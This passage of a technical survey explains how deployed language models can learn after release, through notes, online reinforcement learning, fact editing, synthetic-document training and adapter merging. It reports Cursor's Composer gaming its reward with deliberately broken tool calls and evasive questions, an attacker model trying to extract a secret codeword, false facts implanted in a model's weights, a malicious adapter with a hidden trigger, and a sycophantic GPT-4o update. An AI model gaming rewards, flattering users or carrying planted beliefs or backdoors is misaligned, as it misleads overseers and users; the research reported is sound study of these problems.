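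The main objection is that people can't put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the knowledge they can't express tacit knowledge. An experienced bookkeeper may suspect that an invoice is fraudulent before being able to say why, and a note can't record a reason that nobody has identified. In Anderson's account of practice, a beginner works from stated facts and only later acts without recalling them. A model that depends on a note stays at the beginner's stage, because it has to read and interpret the note again for every invoice.

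Some of this matters less for an AI system than for a person. A model reads a page of notes in a moment, and a saved program runs without anyone interpreting it. A model can also learn a pattern from raw records that nobody has described. Given 200 invoices that the bookkeeper flagged and 200 that passed, it might pick up what the flagged ones have in common. This could explain why Sonnet gained more from its full history than from its own notes, though the notes may just have been poor. However, learning this way would rely on finding patterns, one of the abilities that got worse with length in *LEAPS*.

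AI systems often fail even when they have the right text. In the bank tasks, the best published models succeeded only about 40% of the time even when the documents they needed were already in the context window. In Li and colleagues' tests, systems given expert-written skills still failed about half their tasks. These failures could come from missing tacit skill or from ordinary slips in long tasks. The written skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that written instructions help most where a model's training left gaps.

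The benefit a system gets from its notes also depends on the model that reads them. On their fourth attempt at the same 97 bank tasks, after the same kind of corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48 and Mistral Large solved 23.

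## Can a system learn from its work by changing its weights?

Notes don't change the model that reads them. The vendor of the accounts assistant could change the model by training it on records of its own work, but these are much worse data than developers use before release. Developers choose the problems for that earlier training and can run each one as often as they like, whereas a deployed system gets whatever work comes in, and often nobody says whether it did the work well.

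### Why feedback from real work is hard to use

Feedback can arrive late or not at all. An auditor may find a miscoded invoice a year later, after the vendor has replaced the model that coded it. A lack of response is also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that suggests code to programmers and records a rejection if the programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds, even though the programmer may have been answering the phone. A model can also score its own answers. In TTRL, a method Hou and colleagues describe, the model answers a question many times and training treats the most common answer as correct, which reinforces the error when that answer is wrong.

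Real events also happen only once, while many reinforcement-learning methods need several attempts at the same problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, gives attempt i the credit

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Here r is an attempt's score and k is the number of attempts. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of 0.5 and each failure −0.5. If there is only one attempt, as when the department closes its March books, the average equals that attempt's own score, so the credit is always zero and the model learns nothing.

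Recent work is also a poor sample of the whole job. July's invoices include no year-end adjustments, so a model trained only on them may get worse at those adjustments. The vendor may have no right to use the records. They contain prices and bank details, and a model trained on one customer's data might reveal them to another. Training on the customer's own computers avoids sending the data elsewhere but usually requires a small model.

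### Learning from polite users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this kind of training on a simulated shopping assistant with 600 million weights. The assistant handled 30 requests a day. Each night the software trained an adapter on the attempts a "judge" had accepted, along with some recent lessons. Most mornings the assistant took an exam of 50 requests it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100.

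When a judge that knew the true outcome graded the model's attempts, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week, and in a year-long run it stayed between 55 and 64. No deployed system has such a judge. When the model judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, its score peaked at about 52 around day 6, fell to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Scores for three other adapter designs also declined.

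Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. One version counted thanks as approval. For example, it gave the top score to an attempt in which a shopper asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly and left. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such misjudged failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the results with the ideal judge for two weeks, but it accepted so few lessons that the skill then faded, by day 60, to the level reached with self-judging.

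Interpreting users' replies more accurately can't help when the users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures where the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, a supplier might thank the accounts assistant for confirming a payment that never went out.

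These were very small models with simulated users, and what they learned in the shop was narrow. With the ideal judge, the assistant went from buying something on 19% of exam requests to 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. Still, across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually ended worse (a rank correlation of −0.81). A few wrong lessons matter so much because the model trained each night produces the next day's training data.

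### From written lessons to weights

If nobody scores the work, a model may still be able to learn from what happened next. In March 2026 Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, proposed a method for doing this with text alone. Each round has four steps:

1. The deployed model works, and the user's software saves records of what it did and what happened.
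2. The same model reads 15 to 50 of these records one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list. It does this ten times, which produces ten lists.
3. The developer cuts further records at each point where the model had to act. A student copy of the model writes its next action without any lessons. A frozen teacher copy, with one of the lists in its context window, gives its own probabilities for every token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.
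4. The developer deploys the student, which produces the records for the next round.

The third step is on-policy distillation. It resembles the self-distillation methods that reduce forgetting, except that the teacher receives lessons instead of a worked example. The student generates only one action at a time, so the developer never needs access to the user's systems.

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the method on two small grid games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, it must push a box onto a target. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights won 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at first, 23.8% with its lessons in the context window, and 31.1% after training, with the lessons removed from the window. In Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights won 7.5%, 18.2% and 21.4% of games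 at the same three stages. Training it on raw records instead of lessons left it at 7.8%.

Pass rates kept rising in later rounds, and models with 4 and 8 billion weights also improved at Frozen Lake over two rounds. By the third round, the smallest model's answers were about 30% shorter. Its score on an unrelated instruction-following test stayed close to the original over two rounds, whereas training on the teacher's own outputs lowered that score.

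The games are far simpler than bookkeeping, and even the trained 1.7-billion-weight model lost most of them. Each round also used 1,280 or 6,400 game records. The accounts department would take more than a century to produce 1,280 monthly closes, but it would process that many invoices in a few days.

### A hundred hostile conversations

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needed much less experience. The system, released in June 2026, trains an adapter while the model is in use. The researchers gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model rules to follow, such as keeping a codeword secret, while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts in each of 100 scenarios and adjusted its approach after each failure. A program checked every reply against the rules.

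The system reuses conversations to learn more from each one. It stores recent conversations in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 32 examples. Developers also use replay to prevent forgetting, but for that purpose they replay old data. Each example stays in the buffer for a limited number of updates, because the current model grows less like the version that produced the example. The software partly corrects for this difference by comparing how likely the two versions are to give the stored reply, and it limits how much an outdated example can count.

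The table compares two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, with self-distillation, in which the teacher copy of the model receives the checking program's feedback. It also includes a frozen model with feedback from earlier scenarios in its context window.

| Method | Rules kept in later, unseen scenarios | Forgetting of earlier scenarios (points) | Rules kept in all 100 scenarios at the end |
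|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

With self-distillation, the final score was 45.3% when the system dropped examples after one update and 75.2% when it kept them for up to 50 updates. REINFORCE++ collapsed at the 50-update limit. A training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60 seconds, so running a hundred scenarios one after another would take 50 to 100 minutes.

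This is fast learning, but the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the 61.2% on unseen ones is a better measure. Finding a good learning rate and replay limit took extra runs, which a business with one stream of customers couldn't do. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only within this task, not on unrelated skills. Their program also graded every reply immediately and accurately, and most deployed systems lack that kind of feedback.

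### Are weights better than context?

Putting past feedback in the context window didn't help the model resist attacks, but context worked better than changing the weights in other experiments. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers used a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The table gives success rates averaged over five task orders. "Past successes" means the model had its earlier successful attempts in its context window.

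| What changed between tasks | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context, with past successes | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights (GRPO) | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

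The results probably differ from those of CLaaS because the tasks offered different things to learn. Past attempts in a code repository contain reusable facts, such as which file does what. Fallah and colleagues point out that each of their scenarios combined rules in a new way, so earlier examples were less useful. The methods also differed in detail. Self-distillation, the best method in CLaaS, did worse than no learning in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests.

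Changing the weights added only 2.2 points to the best context method, which is not much more than the uncertainty in each average. It added between 1.1 and 6.3 points to the three weaker methods. When the model could see its past attempts, it increasingly submitted database answers without running a query to check them. Training the weights with GRPO brought the checks back. For the accounts assistant, the courier rule might be better kept in notes, while training could preserve the habit of checking an invoice before posting it.

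With GRPO, the model made 16 parallel attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment, which real work wouldn't allow. Even with this advantage, weight updates did worse than context.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained models on its users' responses since at least 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company releases a new version, collects responses and starts the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

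They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of it being useful is lower than 25%.

By the company's own measurements, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The improvement came mainly from leaving out unwanted suggestions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

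*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes applying a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests whether the model has lost abilities. If the tests go well, it releases the new version about five hours after the cycle began. The short cycle keeps the training close to on-policy.

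Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. It reported that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and its post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The model also found ways to avoid bad scores. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor started counting broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an automatic test, because they notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for programming,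 where users can often run the code straight away, but the argument fails for Kongsilp's customers, who couldn't check the result.

Cursor also has far more data than most customers could supply. Its researchers say that user feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. The method therefore suits a vendor that pools data from thousands of customers better than it suits a single accounts department, although Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

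### Models that train while they read

A model can also learn while it runs. An ordinary transformer stores numbers for every token it has read and uses all of them to produce the next one, so it slows down as the text grows. In test-time training, the model instead adjusts some of its weights as it reads to get better at predicting that text. Researchers call these adjustable weights "fast weights." Each next token shows whether the model's prediction was right, so no user has to score anything.

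*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) also trains the model's starting weights so that these later adjustments work well. The time per token stays constant however long the text is. At 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times faster than one that compares each token with all the earlier ones, and it kept its advantage in predicting text as the length increased.

Updating all the weights of an existing model this way would be too slow. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that a single update on a 100,000-token text takes as much computing as writing about 120,000 tokens. Changing the weights makes the numbers stored for earlier tokens out of date, so the model has to process the whole text again. The paper instead changes only the weights that determine what the model looks for in earlier text, so the stored numbers stay valid. *Test-Time Training with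 Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a formula instead of repeated training steps to write the prompt into fast weights before the model answers.

Titans, a design that Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025, has a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. Text that the memory predicts badly causes a larger change, and older content gradually decays. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to several memories that update at different rates. One block of weights might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand, so the slower block keeps what the faster one overwrites. The researchers built a model called Hope this way, compared it with transformers on long texts, and examined how to adapt an existing model to learn continually.

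Most of these methods don't yet give a system lasting skills. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that test-time training usually adapts a model to one input or task and then resets it, so the accounts assistant would still lose Monday's courier rule by Tuesday. The "sleep" phase that Google researchers described in October 2026 is meant to give systems skills that last.

### What the largest developers do

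Continuous updating changes the weights while the system is in use, as CLaaS does when it loads a new adapter into a running server. In periodic retraining, a developer collects a batch of data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Cursor's method is periodic, though its cycle takes hours instead of months.

As of December 2026, releasing new versions was the only way OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publicly known to update their general-purpose models. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind each model identifier fixed, which rules out continuous updating under one identifier. Cursor wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Cursor competes with these providers, and a laboratory could be updating its internal models more often.

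Some deployment data does reach these new versions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company later said that the update's training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have contributed to the problem.

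## Can new facts be written into a model's weights?

A model goes out of date in the months before its developer releases a new one. When Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister in July 2024, models trained before then kept naming Sunak. The harness can correct this by putting the new name in the context window. Researchers have also tried to change such facts in the weights, either by calculating a small adjustment to a few matrices or by training the model on generated text about the new fact.

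### Where a model keeps a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of a network that recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal numbers as it predicted "Seattle". They then added noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They ran the model with this noise many times, each time restoring the saved numbers at one place in the network.

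Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single place, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own, and little came through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

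### Changing one fact with ROME

Their editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats one matrix W in a feed-forward block as a store. The matrix receives a key, a vector that represents the subject, and turns it into a value, a vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. To change the British prime minister, the software takes three steps:

1. It gives the model "the United Kingdom" after 50 random openings and averages the resulting keys to get k\*.
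2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes "Keir Starmer" the likely answer when a prompt asks for the prime minister. The weights stay fixed during this search, and a penalty keeps the model's completions of "The United Kingdom is a" close to the original ones.
3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

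The first bracket is the gap between the new value and the current one, and C summarises keys collected from Wikipedia text. Many changes to W would give the UK its new value, but this one alters the other keys' values least, measured by total squared error.

A simple example is a store with only two weights, (0, 1), where each value is a single number. The UK's key is (1, 1), so its value is 1, which stands for Sunak. France's key is (1, 0), so its value is 0. The smallest change that gives the UK the value 2, for Starmer, adds 0.5 to both weights. This also changes France's value to 0.5. ROME takes France's key into account and raises only the second weight, to (0, 2), which gives the UK 2 and leaves France at 0.

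Two weights can't also fit a third country with the key (0, 1), just as they couldn't fit a third task. ROME would add 0.5 to both weights, leaving France and the third country each wrong by 0.5. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but a model stores far more facts than that, so some interference is likely.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit wasn't meant to change, the right answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement worked equally well on the original wording, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. These scores only measure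 which of two answers is more probable, which is an easier test than having the model produce the right one.

### What the edit misses

The edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject. The table shows how this should affect the model's answers to related questions about the prime minister. The table's entries are inferred from how the method works, not measured.

| Question | Subject the model looks up | Expected answer after the edit |
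|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's prime minister? | United Kingdom | Starmer |
| Which country does Keir Starmer lead? | Keir Starmer | Unchanged |
| What office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Rishi Sunak | Prime minister |
| Which party governs the UK? | United Kingdom | Probably still the Conservatives |

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a second edit. The party is less certain because the edit changes the UK's value, but nothing in the second step requires a new party. A model may also make up facts to fill the gaps. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

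### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. The same group introduced a version for large batches, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In each, it looks for the change Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

K₀ holds the keys whose values should stay the same, K₁ the keys of the facts to edit, and V₁ their new values. The number λ sets how much the old facts count. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the methods is that ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT allows a small error. This lets MEMIT calculate many edits together. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion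 weights, took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each. Every fact still needs a separate edit for its reverse.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a stricter rule, ΔK₀ = 0, so that the change has no effect on the protected keys. It projects the change onto their null space, the directions that none of those keys use. This is gradient projection applied to stored facts, so protecting more keys leaves less room for edits. AlphaEdit also treats directions that the protected keys barely use as free, so its protection is approximate.

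Damage builds up when a developer makes edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compares 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-J made with MEMIT against edits made with ROME. Under both methods, the model got steadily worse at facts about similar subjects. ROME's new edits succeeded every time until the model collapsed, and a single bad edit could cause the collapse. MEMIT's new edits succeeded less reliably but left the model more stable, while ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

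### Study material that the model writes itself

A developer could instead train the model on a news report about the new prime minister, but training on one text teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. It answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% afterwards.

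Their system, SEAL, has the model prepare its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes a list of implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. From a report on the election, it might write that Labour now governs, that Sunak has left office, and that Starmer appoints the cabinet. The software then trains an adapter on this list and the original passage.

An outer loop of reinforcement learning improves the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The software trains a fresh copy of the model on each one, tests that copy on questions about the passage, and keeps the self-edit with the best score. It then fine-tunes the original model to write more lists like the 50 it kept. A round takes about six hours on two H100 graphics chips, because the software trains and tests a copy three times for each self-edit, or 750 times in all.

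The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage after two rounds. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages in a single training run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
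| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The form of the study material matters as much as the reinforcement learning loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite each passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement learning, more than SEAL's 47.0%. Two rounds of the loop raised this to 55.6%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends this work by having the model write its own instructions for preparing the material.

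The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, which news reports rarely include. A developer could run the loop once on passages that come with such questions, then use the trained model on new text.

Successive updates caused forgetting. The researchers trained the model on a self-edit for each passage in a series, retesting it on all the earlier passages after every update. Its scores on those passages fell gradually but did not collapse. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and the researchers suggest either penalising the model in the reward when it loses earlier answers or restricting updates as AlphaEdit does.

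### Is an implanted fact held as a belief?

A model may repeat a new fact when asked about it directly but fail to use it everywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the original training, a property they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

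They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, with a separate edit for each statement in a longer description. The third was training an adapter on 40,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook chapters. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to mention the fact in unrelated answers.

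The tests covered three things:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, all without any mention of the false temperature in the question.
- **Resistance to pressure.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.
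- **Internal numbers.** The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal numbers.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. With the system prompt, the model applied most facts in its work but often gave them up under pressure. Training on documents worked well for both applying and keeping facts, except the least plausible ones. An ordinary probe classed most facts implanted by prompt or by documents as true. The researchers therefore also trained a stricter probe on examples of implanted facts, using a smaller model with 8 billion weights. The table shows the results for document training.

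| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Detected none |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
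| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Detection by a probe is weaker evidence that a model disbelieves a claim, because generated documents differ from ordinary text in other ways. For example, they contain more expressions of surprise, which the probe may have detected.

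These results are encouraging for ordinary updates, such as the name of a new prime minister, because events after the end of the training data were the easiest facts to implant. However, many of the invented events already seemed plausible to the model before any training. The results also mean that a model could learn a mistake in the generated documents as firmly as a true fact. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering had little effect on the false facts it had learned.

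*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looks for a method that takes less compute. It trains a model on generated documents with the relevant facts listed in its prompt, so that a user can later supply a new fact there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but when repeatedly challenged, the model still gave up these facts more readily than facts it had learned from documents.

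### Invented news from the 2030s

Real news is a poor test of updating because later models learn it in pre-training. Any model released today, for example, has already learned that Keir Starmer became UK prime minister. False facts avoid this problem but can conflict with other facts the model has learned. If an edit moves the UK to Oceania, a question about British teams in the European football championship has no sensible answer.

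Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid both problems by using invented future events. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and a typhoon that causes floods in Okinawa. Language models drafted the events, and people checked that they were consistent. Some questions test a single fact, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Others require a chain of about three facts, and causal questions cover likely consequences that the facts don't state.

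In their training method, Synapse, GPT-4.1 first writes news articles of about 1,000 words from a list of the new facts. The smaller model trains on these articles, then on questions that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer contains reasoning that leads to the new fact, while the rejected one is out of date, made up, or a refusal to answer. For questions that can't be answered from the facts, the preference is reversed, so the model learns to decline. Half of the question data is general material unrelated to the events, which limits forgetting.

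The table shows accuracy on 1,314 questions after the researchers added 542 facts to Llama 3.1 8B. IKE, a competing method, puts facts in the context window without changing the weights.

| Method | Single fact | Chain of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.7% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| MEMIT | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| IKE, 32 retrieved facts | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
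| IKE, all 542 facts | 92.9% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| Synapse | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| Synapse with 10 retrieved facts | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

Overall, Synapse answered about 74% of questions correctly and IKE with 32 facts answered 64%. Direct editing failed almost completely and often left the model producing incoherent text. Zheng and colleagues think this is because editing changes what a model has stored about familiar subjects, while most of the people and storms in the benchmark are new to it. The test is therefore harder for these methods than updating a fact about a familiar subject, such as who a country's prime minister is.

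Synapse did worse than IKE on single facts, mainly because it got exact numbers wrong. Of the questions that IKE got right and Synapse got wrong, 64% asked for a number, such as a wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the context window removed these errors.

Synapse's lead comes almost entirely from the questions about consequences, and some of it probably reflects fewer refusals. Models given the facts in the context window declined to answer 44% of these questions, while Synapse's training penalised needless refusals. The researchers argue that the lead comes from their method, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated material did no better than IKE. But that fine-tuning used only the preferred answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better knowledge from that of fewer refusals. On chains of facts, putting all 542 facts in the context window beat Synapse alone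 and nearly matched Synapse with retrieval.

Training on the new facts alone damages other abilities. The Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 44.5% to 40.4%, but only to 43.8% when the training included the general material. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model 100 false changes to existing facts. Afterwards it answered only 10% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same correctly. Adding examples of unchanged facts to the training raised this to 52%.

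### When to look a fact up

Stored text is better for most single facts. The accounts assistant needs a supplier's bank details to be exactly right, and trained models recall exact numbers least reliably. A clerk can also check and correct stored text in seconds. Synapse took nearly an hour to add 20 facts to a model's weights and about 26 hours to add 542, with most of that time spent generating text.

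Writing facts into the weights makes more sense when a change affects many answers and applies to every user. Suppose a government reforms its rules on business expenses. A question about a staff party may not mention the reform, so a search of stored text might miss the new rules, and the model would answer from the old ones in its weights. A vendor could train the model on generated documents about the reform and keep the exact thresholds and rates as text for the model to look up.

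Direct editing is hard to recommend for either purpose. It changes a fact in seconds, but the evidence so far suggests that the model can fail to update other facts that follow from the change, and that the damage to the model grows as edits accumulate.

A vendor would also have to decide how to make the next update. Zheng and colleagues added all their facts in one batch and have not tested repeated rounds. SEAL's scores on earlier passages fell with each new passage. So it may be safer to keep a list of every new fact and retrain from the original model each time, although this takes longer as the list grows. Synapse took about 73 hours with 1,536 facts.

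## Can a skill be installed without training?

The accounts department could copy the sister company's courier adapter and use it the same morning. Researchers have also added several trained skills together, built networks that turn a written description into an adapter, and let one model edit another's weights. In one recent experiment, a model edited its own weights, also without training.

### Copying a file

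An adapter is quick to copy because it is small. Take a model with weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 16. For each matrix, the adapter's two thin matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights. An adapter that covers 128 matrices has about 16.8 million weights, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each. An office connection of 1 gigabit a second transfers it in

$$\frac{33.6 \times 10^6 \times 8}{10^9} \approx 0.27 \text{ seconds}$$

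A whole model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes 160 seconds over a data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second, or almost four and a half hours over the office connection. These times don't include loading the file and testing the result.

The file works only with the model its developer trained it on. An adapter for matrices 4,096 wide doesn't fit a model with matrices 5,120 wide. Even two models of the same design normally can't share an adapter if they were trained separately, because the same unit can have a different role in each. Suppose the sister company's model and the department's model came from different training runs but code invoices equally well. In the sister company's model, unit 1 responds to courier invoices and unit 2 to rent invoices, while in the department's model the roles are reversed. An adapter that strengthens the connection from unit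 1 to "marketing" would correct the coding of courier invoices at the sister company, but it would make the department's model code rent invoices as marketing.

A customer therefore usually has to train its adapters again when its vendor releases a new model. An old adapter may still partly work if the new model is a lightly retrained version of the old one, since most weights will have changed only a little. Written notes carry over much more easily. For example, Mistral Large used notes that Claude had written about bank customers.

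It is also hard to tell what an adapter does by looking at it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra inspect weights as plain text without running any code. Astra picked out a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases, but it never described the malicious behaviour or found its trigger.

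### Adding skills together

A developer may want one model with several skills that different teams trained separately. If every team started from the same original weights θ₀, the developer can subtract θ₀ from each team's fine-tuned weights. Researchers call the difference a task vector, τ. For a single weight matrix, an adapter's product BA is already a task vector. The developer then merges the skills by adding the vectors to the original weights:

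$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

The number λ scales the changes, and the developer chooses it by testing a few values. Merging requires neither gradient descent nor the teams' training data.

The network with two weights shows when this works. Two copies start with weights at (0, 0). One learns task A, which is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and its weights end at (0.5, 0.5). The other learns task B, which is to output 1 for the input (1, −1), and its weights end at (0.5, −0.5). The task vectors add up to (1, 0), which solves both tasks exactly because the dot product of the two inputs is zero.

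If the other task has the input (1, 0) instead, training on it alone gives (1, 0), and adding A's vector gives (1.5, 0.5). The outputs are then 2 for A and 1.5 for the other task, though both targets are 1, because the two copies raised w₁ separately. With λ at 0.5, A's output is correct, but the other is 0.75. Training on both tasks together would give (1, 0), which solves both.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), using image-recognition models fine-tuned on eight tasks such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept an average of about 99% of the separately trained models' accuracy. When they added all eight, their best merged model kept about 91%.

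Smaller models lose more accuracy when skills are merged. In *TIES-Merging* (2023), Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged eight such skills into a smaller image model. Separate models averaged just over 90% accuracy, while a model merged with an earlier method averaged about 70%. Their own method drops the smallest changes and, where task vectors would change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. It averaged about 74%, well below the 89% the same model reached when trained on all eight tasks together.

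Merging adapters makes sense for a vendor whose customers will share their adapters but not their invoices. The accounts department has little reason to merge its payables and payroll adapters, because it can switch between them.

### An adapter from a written description

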